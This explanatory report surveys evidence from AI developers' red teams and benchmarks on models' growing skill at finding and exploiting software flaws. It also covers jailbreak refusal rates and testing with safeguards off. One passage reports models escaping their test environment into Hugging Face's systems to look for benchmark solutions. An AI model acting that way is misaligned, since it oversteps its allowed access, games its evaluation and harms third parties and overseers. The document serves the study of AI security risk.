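# How fast AI models are improving at finding and exploiting software flaws: the evidence from developers' red teams

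## What finding and exploiting a software flaw involves, and who tests AI models for it

Companies that develop large AI models employ teams to find out how people could misuse a new model. Much of that work concerns computer security. Testers ask a model to find a flaw in a piece of software, or give it a known flaw and ask for a working attack. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can use to make software do something its security rules forbid. An *exploit* is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain a capability those rules forbid.

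AI models became good at finding flaws first and at exploiting them soon after. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still rated Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On April 7, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that a newer Anthropic model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the top cybersecurity level of the company's own risk scale, which none of its earlier models had reached.

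Most of these reports come from the companies that sell the models, and they measure different things. A model that crashes a video player and one that takes over a laptop through a web page have both "found a vulnerability", but getting from a crash to a takeover requires a lot more skilled work. The stages of that work are the same for a human attacker and a model.

### From a bug to an attack

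A digital guest book might store each visitor's name in a stretch of memory with room for twenty characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, a longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

Someone first has to notice the missing check. A student would spot it in a program of a hundred lines, but real programs can run to millions. A missing check in one file is also often harmless because code in another file does the checking, so at this stage the attacker has only a suspicion of a flaw.

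An input triggers the flaw if its overlong name reaches the faulty line without a web form or filter shortening it first. The guest book then crashes. Such an input is called a *proof of concept*, because it shows that the flaw is real, even if it gives an attacker nothing useful. Crashes suit testers because software can confirm them. Carlini and colleagues use a tool called Address Sanitizer, which detects forbidden memory access as it happens and so separates real memory errors from false ones the model reported.

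An attacker needs control over the program, which a crash alone doesn't give. The spilled characters have to overwrite something that matters with values the attacker picked, and the guest book has to keep running afterwards. An attacker who manages this has an *exploit primitive*, a partial capability, such as reading forbidden memory, that can be used to build a full exploit. Many flaws never become full exploits. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets a malicious file write a few bytes where it should not. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn that error into a working exploit.

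The usual goal is *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run instructions of the attacker's choice on the target. One primitive, such as the ability to overwrite memory, is seldom enough, because modern operating systems randomise where code and data sit in memory and the attacker does not know what they will overwrite. Learning the layout generally takes a second flaw that leaks information, which the attacker must combine with the first. Mythos Preview's successful attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, combined two, three and sometimes four vulnerabilities.

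Even after achieving code execution, an attacker may still be inside a *sandbox*, a sealed compartment that cuts a program off from the rest of the machine. Browsers open web pages inside one. Escaping requires a flaw in the sandbox itself, and controlling the whole computer often requires another, to turn an ordinary user into an administrator. An *exploit chain* combines several exploits to get through successive layers of defence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, describes how the model ran its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that executes web-page programs. Irregular had disabled the content sandbox for the test and noted that a complete attack would also need a sandbox escape.

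Each stage is harder than the one before it, partly because the attacker must keep everything that worked so far and add something new. The attacker also gets less feedback, since a crash is easy to see but an exploit that is almost right usually just fails. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, a strong model, found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart on a shared computer, but could not produce a functional exploit from it. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model also found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. All its working Linux attacks started from an account already on the machine.

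This ladder is a simplification. The difficulty of the later rungs depends on where in the code the flaw is. For a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the protections that normally block this kind of attack happened not to apply. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have thought it unexploitable from reading the source code, and only trying to exploit it settled the question. Logic flaws skip the middle rungs. If a login page lets people in without a password, an attacker doesn't need to corrupt memory. The program doesn't crash either, so testers can't use crashes as an automatic check.

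### Terms that change what a result means

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers when someone finds it. An *N-day* is one that somebody has already disclosed, usually with a patch available. Testers like zero-days because a model cannot have memorised the answer from its training data. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. Many machines run for months without the patch, and an attacker can study the patch to locate the flaw.

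A *hardened target* is software or a network running with its protective measures switched on. The same document can contain results against both hardened and unhardened targets. Carlini and colleagues describe zero-day exploits that worked on fully hardened systems, but their much-quoted Firefox benchmark used a stand-in for one browser process, without the sandbox and other outer defences. Hardening also varies in degree. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra partly on attacks that experts had it attempt against a hardened browser and operating system. Two months later, in tests of its successor GPT-6.2, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

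A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies tools, instructions and a working loop. Anthropic's simple harness for this work consists of an isolated container holding the program and its source code, the company's coding tool Claude Code, and a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program to test any bug it suspects, and either writes a bug report or concludes that there is no bug. To spread the search, the team has the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then assigns separate copies of the model to different files, starting with the most likely. A final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and worth pursuing.

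*Elicitation* is the effort that testers spend on prompts, tools, harness and budget to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, and a jump between two reports may come partly from a better harness. The *token budget* is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that a model may read and write during one attempt. The budget for one successful attempt can understate the cost of finding a flaw. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so the larger figure is the fairer measure of what the flaw cost to find.

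### The teams and their publications

A *red team* attacks its own side to find weak points before an enemy does. AI developers use the term both for trying to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards and for measuring what the model can do without them. Claims about how fast models are improving at hacking rest on these measurements.

Anthropic gives this work to its Frontier Red Team, which covers cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. One of the 38 posts the team lists is about another developer's model, GLM-5.3, which the team considers strong at building exploits and lacking in meaningful safeguards. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) ties the tests to capability thresholds that would call for stronger security, and argues that planning them in advance helps Anthropic move faster, a business reason as well as a safety one. The Mythos Preview post appeared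 on the day Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected companies and open-source developers early access. Anthropic also issues system cards, and separate risk reports in which it weighs a model's capabilities against its safeguards.

A *system card* is the long technical document that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI reports its cyber results there as part of the assessments under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined public and private automated benchmarks with expert assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations that informed its top cybersecurity rating and for "additional informational assessments". Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised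 the alignment section six days later, partly to clarify how one of its tests related to the model's training.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs cyber evaluations of the Gemini models under its Frontier Safety Framework and reports the results alongside its model releases. DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of professional vulnerability researchers, also developed Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches real software for unknown flaws. Big Sleep finds flaws for maintainers to fix, and these findings are hard to convert into a score.

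Outsiders can check only part of what any of these teams claim, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Developers safeguard a released model by training it to refuse certain requests, screening for misuse with separate programs called classifiers, and monitoring accounts. Capability testers often remove some or all of these safeguards, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. Developers need to know the difference because someone may get around the safeguards or obtain privileged access. OpenAI also plans for a model taking harmful actions that no user asked for.

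OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, gives a measure of the difference between what a model can do and what users can get it to do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level screening, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports how the tiers compared when OpenAI tested them on one set of sensitive requests in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on Sol and available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Removing the screening made little difference, so the refusals trained into Sol must account for nearly all the blocked requests.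 Cyber's much higher figure is probably also mostly due to fewer refusals, although OpenAI trained it to be better at the work too.

"Safeguards off" can mean several settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives exploit scores from runs without production safeguards, whereas the version on sale refuses even to write proof-of-concept exploits. The scores are also the best at any effort setting, and they come from a research environment or a developer interface that may behave differently from ChatGPT. The results in *Path to Astra*, by contrast, reflect Daybreak Blue access, under which a model can still refuse requests, and those refusals can lower a capability score. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the specialised GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, "including those Astra attempted without refusing the request",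 which implies that Astra refused some.

The cleanest design keeps the model the same and varies the safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for biology in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testing the model with full production safeguards, with the classifiers off, and in an unreleased variant without biological safeguards. On one set of requests, an early variant with the classifiers off rarely refused, while every production variant refused every one.

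A new model can be more capable than its predecessor but also more restricted. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved code execution more often than GPT-6 Astra in an internal OpenAI test. But according to Infobae, OpenAI conceded that the released model is less useful for permitted security work because the company tightened its default restrictions.

These restrictions can still fail. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An ordinary user gets far less capability than the scores suggest, but it is harder to say how much a patient attacker gets. Testing models with looser restrictions is also risky. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports that during tests with reduced cyber refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger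 unreleased model got out of OpenAI's test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for solutions to the benchmark they were being tested on.

### The models that recur

- **Claude Opus 4.6** (Anthropic): February 2026, on general release.
- **Claude Mythos Preview** (Anthropic): April 7, 2026, for Project Glasswing participants only.
- **Claude Mythos 5** (Anthropic): June 2026.
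- **GPT-5.5** (OpenAI): before July 2026, with a security-trained version, GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol** (OpenAI): July 2026, the date in The National's *OpenAI unveils 'world's most intelligent model' Astra with cyber security in focus* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on August 10.
- **Gemini 3.8 Flash** (Google): September 2026. OpenAI included it in its comparison tables for GPT-6 Astra, but without any cyber scores.
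- **GPT-6 Astra** (OpenAI): September 3, 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), first for a limited set of organisations and then for paying ChatGPT users.
- **GPT-6 Cyber** (OpenAI): November 5, 2026, the date of OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, at first for selected Daybreak Red customers.
- **GPT-6.2 Astra** (OpenAI): November 17, 2026, on general release with tighter default limits on cyber requests.

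## Hacking competitions and puzzle tests

Red teams took their first tests from competitions for human hackers. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, or CTF, the organiser sets up a small vulnerable program and hides a secret string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. Submitting the right string counts as proof of the break-in. Some challenges involve a website and others a broken encryption scheme. In the "pwn" category, the solver has to take over a program running on a remote server.

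CTFs were an obvious place to start because a script can check a flag, so no expert has to decide whether a crash matters, and each puzzle runs in its own container. Organisers had already sorted the puzzles by difficulty, and human results existed for comparison. The difficulty also suited the models of the time. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes the UK government's AI Security Institute as saying in 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Testers would have learned nothing from asking models to attack a hardened browser in 2024, because every model would have scored zero.

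Automatic scoring also lets developers train models on the puzzles. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Even after that training, it did worse than o3, an older OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level for cybersecurity.

CTF percentages depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Testers write *pass@k* for the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, or 41% for five attempts, 72% for twelve and 96% for thirty. Anthropic used pass@30 for Claude 4 and OpenAI uses pass@12 for its internal set, so the two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

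### Anthropic's early scores

In March 2025 Anthropic concluded from a year of tests, covering four model releases, that Claude had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate. On InterCode CTF, a public set of puzzles written for high-school competitions, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of the puzzles to nearly all of them in under a year. On Cybench, a public set of 40 harder challenges from four competitions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier.

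The undergraduate label is less precise than these scores, because Anthropic cited no results from actual undergraduates. Solving nearly every high-school puzzle shows only that those puzzles have become too easy for the model. The improvement itself looks real. Public puzzles carry a risk of *contamination*, meaning that the answers, or similar material, were in the model's training data. Anthropic wrote its own additional challenges to rule this out and was confident that the gain was genuine.

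The same post shows that a failed test can understate what a model can do with better tools. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested models on simulated networks of about 50 machines, and no model could carry out an attack unaided. When the researchers supplied a purpose-built set of tools called Incalmo, Claude and other models carried out an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

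For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released later in 2025, Anthropic worked with Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Anthropic graded challenges by the time a single person would need, which it admitted was a very rough estimate, and saw no sign that refusals had lowered the scores. Adding up the five categories with published results gives this picture at pass@30:

| Difficulty (time for one person) | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
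|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 1.5 hours) | 23 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Medium (1.5 to 4 hours) | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Hard (well over 4 hours) | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Even with thirty attempts at each puzzle, the stronger model solved only about a quarter of those that would take a person more than an hour and a half. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the same number of solves as Anthropic's system card, 31 for Opus 4 and 25 for Sonnet 4, but out of 48 challenges, for success rates of 65% and 52%. The category counts in the system card add up to 58 challenges, which would make the rates 53% and 43%. The reason for the mismatch is unclear, so the higher percentages deserve some caution.

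Irregular's descriptions of individual runs are more informative than the totals. One web challenge required several steps in the right order, ending with the flag inside a PDF. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts and Opus 4 in well over half. Small unexpected problems still caused the models to fail. Sonnet 4, for example, tried to save a script to a folder that didn't exist. It correctly identified the problem and created the folder, but then abandoned the plan that required the script. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), published that July, likewise identifies long plans that run into unexpected obstacles as the main remaining weakness.

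### Claude against human teams

Live competitions are less prone to contamination than any fixed set of puzzles, because the organisers write new challenges for each event. Testers also have only a few days to improve the harness. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) covers seven contests from the first half of that year but does not specify which version of Claude took part. Two were part of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams defend a network against the organisers' red team.

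| Contest (2025) | Kind of contest | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC qualifier, February 8 | Defence, 8 hours | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF, March 7–17 | Puzzles for high-school students, some at expert level | 297th of 10,460; solved 32 of 41 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human, March 14–16 | Puzzles, open field | 30th of 161; solved 19 of 20 |
| Western Regional CCDC final, March 28 | Defence, 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 |
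| PlaidCTF, April 4 | Expert puzzles | Solved none |
| DEF CON qualifier, April 12–14 | Expert puzzles | Solved none |
| Airbnb, June 24–26 | Puzzles, invited technology companies | 39th of about 180; solved 15 of 30 |

Some of these placings overstate Claude's ability and others understate it. Claude finished in the top 3% of all teams at PicoCTF, but more than a third of all teams solved nothing. At HackTheBox, which rewarded speed, the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have placed 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams if it had started on time. In the defence contests, the attackers went easier on Claude in the qualifier, and in the final, unlike the students, it didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

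Claude's trouble with hard problems is clearest in the Airbnb contest. It solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more in the next two days. The best human teams kept solving challenges after Claude had stalled. Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, although about 70% of the teams entered at PlaidCTF also solved none.

Long contests exposed failures that a puzzle suite would probably miss. One server in the CCDC event showed an animated aquarium made of text characters to anyone who logged in. A human would have ignored the animation, but it filled Claude's working memory. The harness then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, which no longer had the goal of logging in.

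In November 2025, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest CTFs, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. That was seven months after Claude's scores of zero, but the model, contest and harness were all different, so the interval is only a loose guide to the pace of improvement.

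### OpenAI's puzzle tests and their retirement

OpenAI built its internal set of puzzles from public capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions and had an in-house expert sort them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. It later reported results only for the professional puzzles, which each required at least two exploitation steps and could not be solved by copying a textbook example. The model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed. Because the puzzles were public, published solutions could have ended up in the training data.

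Scores on the set rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Part of the jump probably came from models' ability to work for longer without help. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked its recent gains in particular to this ability, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. By GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI considered the test saturated and did not run it on the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro. The security vendor MindFort, citing OpenAI's preview system card, puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.7%.

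A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A successor to Sol could gain at most 3.3 points on this set, however much better it was at hacking.

OpenAI used its second puzzle test, CVE-Bench, to measure how consistently a model finds flaws that OpenAI's own experts considered fairly easy to find. Consistency matters because an attacker who needs dozens of noisy attempts is easier to detect. In the test, a model tries to break into copies of real web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and withheld both the source code and the description of the flaw. It called this the "zero-day" setting, although the flaws were already publicly known. Each score was the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three runs.

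Together with a simulated-network test called Cyber Range, these two tests helped decide whether a model might have reached High, the second-highest cybersecurity level on OpenAI's risk scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, and in February 2026 OpenAI treated it as High because it could no longer rule that level out. The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the professional CTFs and scored only slightly higher on CVE-Bench (90% against 87%), but it passed 80% of Cyber Range scenarios, up from 53%. The puzzles were already becoming less useful for telling models apart two months before OpenAI called its CTF set saturated.

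OpenAI retired both puzzle tests in September 2026, when it published the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The replacements include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which start from known flaws in real software. Another new test, Sandbox Bench, still requires models to recover a flag to prove success. Its 22 challenges use software similar to what OpenAI runs internally, and all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra solved 10 of the 22, while Sol, which had a near-perfect score on the puzzles, solved one.

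### From puzzles to real attacks

Sol's result on Sandbox Bench suggests that puzzle scores don't measure the ability to attack real systems. Whoever writes a CTF challenge puts a flaw in it on purpose, so the solver knows that an exploitable flaw exists. The solver also has little code to search, and usually nobody is defending the machine. In real software, most suspicious code turns out not to be exploitable, and an attacker has to decide which leads are worth another day of work.

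OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 against widely used, hardened software for days at a time. The model found credible memory flaws and built some exploit primitives, but it did not produce a complete exploit chain. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them, rather than to too narrow a search. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation of the next model, also reports low success rates against current, commonly used systems.

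The best argument against dismissing puzzle scores as toy results is that the puzzles gave early warning. Claude was mastering high-school CTFs in 2024, and OpenAI's models were solving most of the professional set by late 2025. Working zero-day exploits against real software followed with Mythos Preview in April 2026, within about two years of the early scores.

The argument that puzzle tests gave early warning is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from a single period, in which models were also getting better at programming and at long tasks of every kind. Anthropic attributed Claude 4's higher cyber scores to those general improvements. The puzzles may have detected them early, in which case an ordinary coding test might have given much the same warning.

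Low scores used to be more useful than high ones because they could help rule out danger. Anthropic used its pwn challenges this way, reasoning that a model unable to break into a small vulnerable program was unlikely to manage a real operation. That argument was reasonable when the model had good tools and enough attempts, though the Incalmo experiment shows how poor elicitation can undermine it. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule anything out. OpenAI's CTF set also couldn't have shown when real attacks would become feasible, because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it while still failing to build a full exploit chain against hardened software.

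## Reproducing and exploiting known flaws

By early 2026 the strongest models were solving nearly all the puzzles, and testers had begun to test them on flaws in real software that the maintainers had already patched. The model gets an old version of the program and some information about one flaw. It has to work with the same large codebase as a real attacker, but because the testers know the flaw exists, they can usually check the result automatically.

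Exploiting known flaws is also a threat in itself, because many machines are unpatched. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote working exploits without further help. Each one would traditionally have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. An exploit that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000.

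### Anthropic's Firefox trial

After Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox, Anthropic tested whether the model could also exploit them. An exploit counted only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine, which a web page should never be able to do. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, the model produced two working exploits. Anthropic called both crude because they worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's security features.

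Anthropic then repeated the trial with Mythos Preview, and in April Carlini and colleagues reported 181 working exploits. In 29 further attempts, the model gained control of a register, a storage slot inside the processor, but did not get as far as running the attacker's own code.

According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the test consisted of 250 attempts, five from each of 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. A full exploit earned one point and partial control half a point. Mythos Preview's 181 full exploits therefore amount to 72.4% of attempts, and it succeeded at least partly in 84%. *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the system card's charts, gives the same percentages, along with 0.8% and 15.2% for Opus 4.6. Since 0.8% of 250 is two, Opus 4.6's 2 full exploits and Mythos Preview's 181 came from the same number of attempts.

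Both models attacked a stand-alone copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine rather than a complete browser. The engine ran in a harness that imitated the browser process that handles web content but lacked the sandbox and other outer defences.

Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, whichever crash the attempt had started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those two bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4%, although the model still gained at least partial control 85.2% of the time. Overall, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

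The high score reflects a dangerous skill, because choosing a promising bug was part of the task and an attacker needs only one that works. But it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview can exploit ninety times as many flaws as its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, did better when the two best bugs were removed. Judging from a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised those two bugs as promising but could not turn them into exploit primitives. If so, Mythos Preview's main advantage was in what it did after spotting the right bug.

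In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model in the same line, substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on the trial.

### Triggering a flaw and exploiting it

Some of the best-known benchmarks require much less than a working exploit. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on flaws in open-source projects. The model gets a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it by finding and triggering it. With one attempt at each task, Anthropic measured success rates of 83% for Mythos Preview, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already shown in early February that Claude's success rate on CyberGym had doubled in four months (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*).

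SEC-bench Pro likewise gives credit for triggering or rediscovering a flaw. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* lists OpenAI's June 2026 scores as 63.1% for GPT-5.5 and 69.8% for the security-trained GPT-5.5-Cyber. By September, OpenAI was reporting 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

These scores are a poor guide to how well a model can exploit flaws. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose by about a quarter, while the number of Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181. The newest models also have similar CyberGym scores, so the test may be close to saturation. Machine Heart reports 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

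Part of the contrast may arise because an exploit works only if several steps in a row succeed. If there were five independent steps and a model managed each of them 40% of the time, it would complete the exploit in about 1% of attempts (0.4⁵). At 70% per step, it would succeed in about 17%. Real steps are not independent, and nobody knows how many a given flaw will need. But the calculation shows how a moderate gain in skill can look like a sudden leap when a test counts only finished exploits, which are also what matter to an attacker.

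### ExploitBench

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets between triggering a flaw and fully exploiting it. The test uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch, and has to write an exploit.

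The target is better protected than Anthropic's Firefox stand-in. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the builds are ordinary release versions with standard defences on. Those defences include V8's sandbox, which walls off the memory holding a page's JavaScript objects. ExploitBench doesn't cover the browser's separate sandbox around the whole process. A model that reaches the top of the scale controls the V8 process, which is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab.

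ExploitBench divides the work into 16 capabilities, or flags, in five tiers. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench* names most of them:

| Tier | What the model has to achieve | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the flawed code | 1 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 |
| 3 | Gain primitives inside V8's sandbox, such as reading and writing its memory | 4 |
| 2 | Get out of that sandbox, learn the memory layout, and read and write anywhere in the process | 5 |
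| 1 | Control what the program does next and run arbitrary code | 3 |

Tier 5 takes almost no effort, since the model has the patch, which shows where the flaw is. Software checks all the flags, with no human or AI judge. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that it checks the lower tiers by running the same input on the vulnerable and patched builds and comparing the results. For the higher tiers, the exploit has to pass challenges built into V8 under several random memory layouts, so an address copied from an earlier run will fail.

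A model scores 1 on a flaw if it achieves code execution, and otherwise the number of flags it reached divided by 16. Its percentage is the average score across all 41 flaws. Suppose a model reaches the flawed code, collects all three flags for triggering the flaw and gains all four primitives inside the sandbox, but can't escape the sandbox. It has 8 of the 16 flags and scores 0.5. If it did the same on every flaw, it would score 50% without completing an exploit. A model that achieved code execution on 20 flaws and reached no flags on the other 21 would score 49%. A middling percentage therefore gives little idea of how many exploits a model completed, and the number of flaws with code execution is easier to interpret.

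On that measure, Mythos Preview was far ahead in May 2026, achieving code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round in which the model acts and sees the result. The total combines three attempts with the standard harness and three with a version that prompted the model to keep going if it stopped too early, or to wrap up near the turn limit. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators verified the results from the transcripts.

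No other model achieved code execution with either harness. Bugcrowd credits GPT-5.5 with two flaws, apparently the result that Cheng and colleagues attribute to a proprietary harness. Bugcrowd also reports that GPT-5.5 got past the V8 sandbox about half the time. GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview on CyberGym but completed far fewer V8 exploits.

One of Mythos Preview's exploits particularly impressed Lee. It worked almost every time, while publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. That reliability matters to an attacker who may get only one try. Lee had privately discussed the same technique with the author of an earlier exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information on it.

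In September, OpenAI reported ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, both tested without production safeguards, and listed Claude Opus 5 at 70%. A perfect score requires code execution on all 41 flaws, about twice as many as Mythos Preview had managed in the results published in May. The benchmark thus went from hard to saturated between two models released about five months apart. Sol's score means it fully exploited at most 32 flaws, and the real number could be much lower.

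Differences in testing make the two companies' figures harder to compare. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's score combines five attempts at each flaw, while Mythos Preview's total combines six. OpenAI also uses its own implementation of the test. The turn limit affects results too. In August OpenAI found that Sol, with Daybreak Blue access, beat the security-trained GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard 300 turns, but that the gap narrowed at 600.

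### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more software. It contains 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary applications and libraries from 161 projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with access to their models. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default it does not see the patch.

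As in a hacking competition, the model has to submit a hidden flag. The flag is freshly generated, and only code running with forbidden privileges can read it. But a model with the right flag could have used a different bug or copied a published exploit, so a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt. The attempt counts as a success only if this agent judges that the model really exploited the assigned flaw.

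Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and both times it was wrong, it credited an exploit that had used an unrelated bug. For most models, the testers used both judges and sent disagreements to human reviewers. But Anthropic ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with only the Claude judge, so those models' scores may be slightly too high. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models.

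The main experiment allowed one two-hour attempt per task, with standard software defences and the developers' safety filters turned off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the software defences on.

| Model | Successes with the assigned flaw | Flags captured by any route | Successes that survived with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
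| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |

The tenfold gap between the two Claude models supports the Firefox result on a much broader set of targets. The time limit explains little of this gap. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, with roughly 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours, so the two-hour test understates what it can do.

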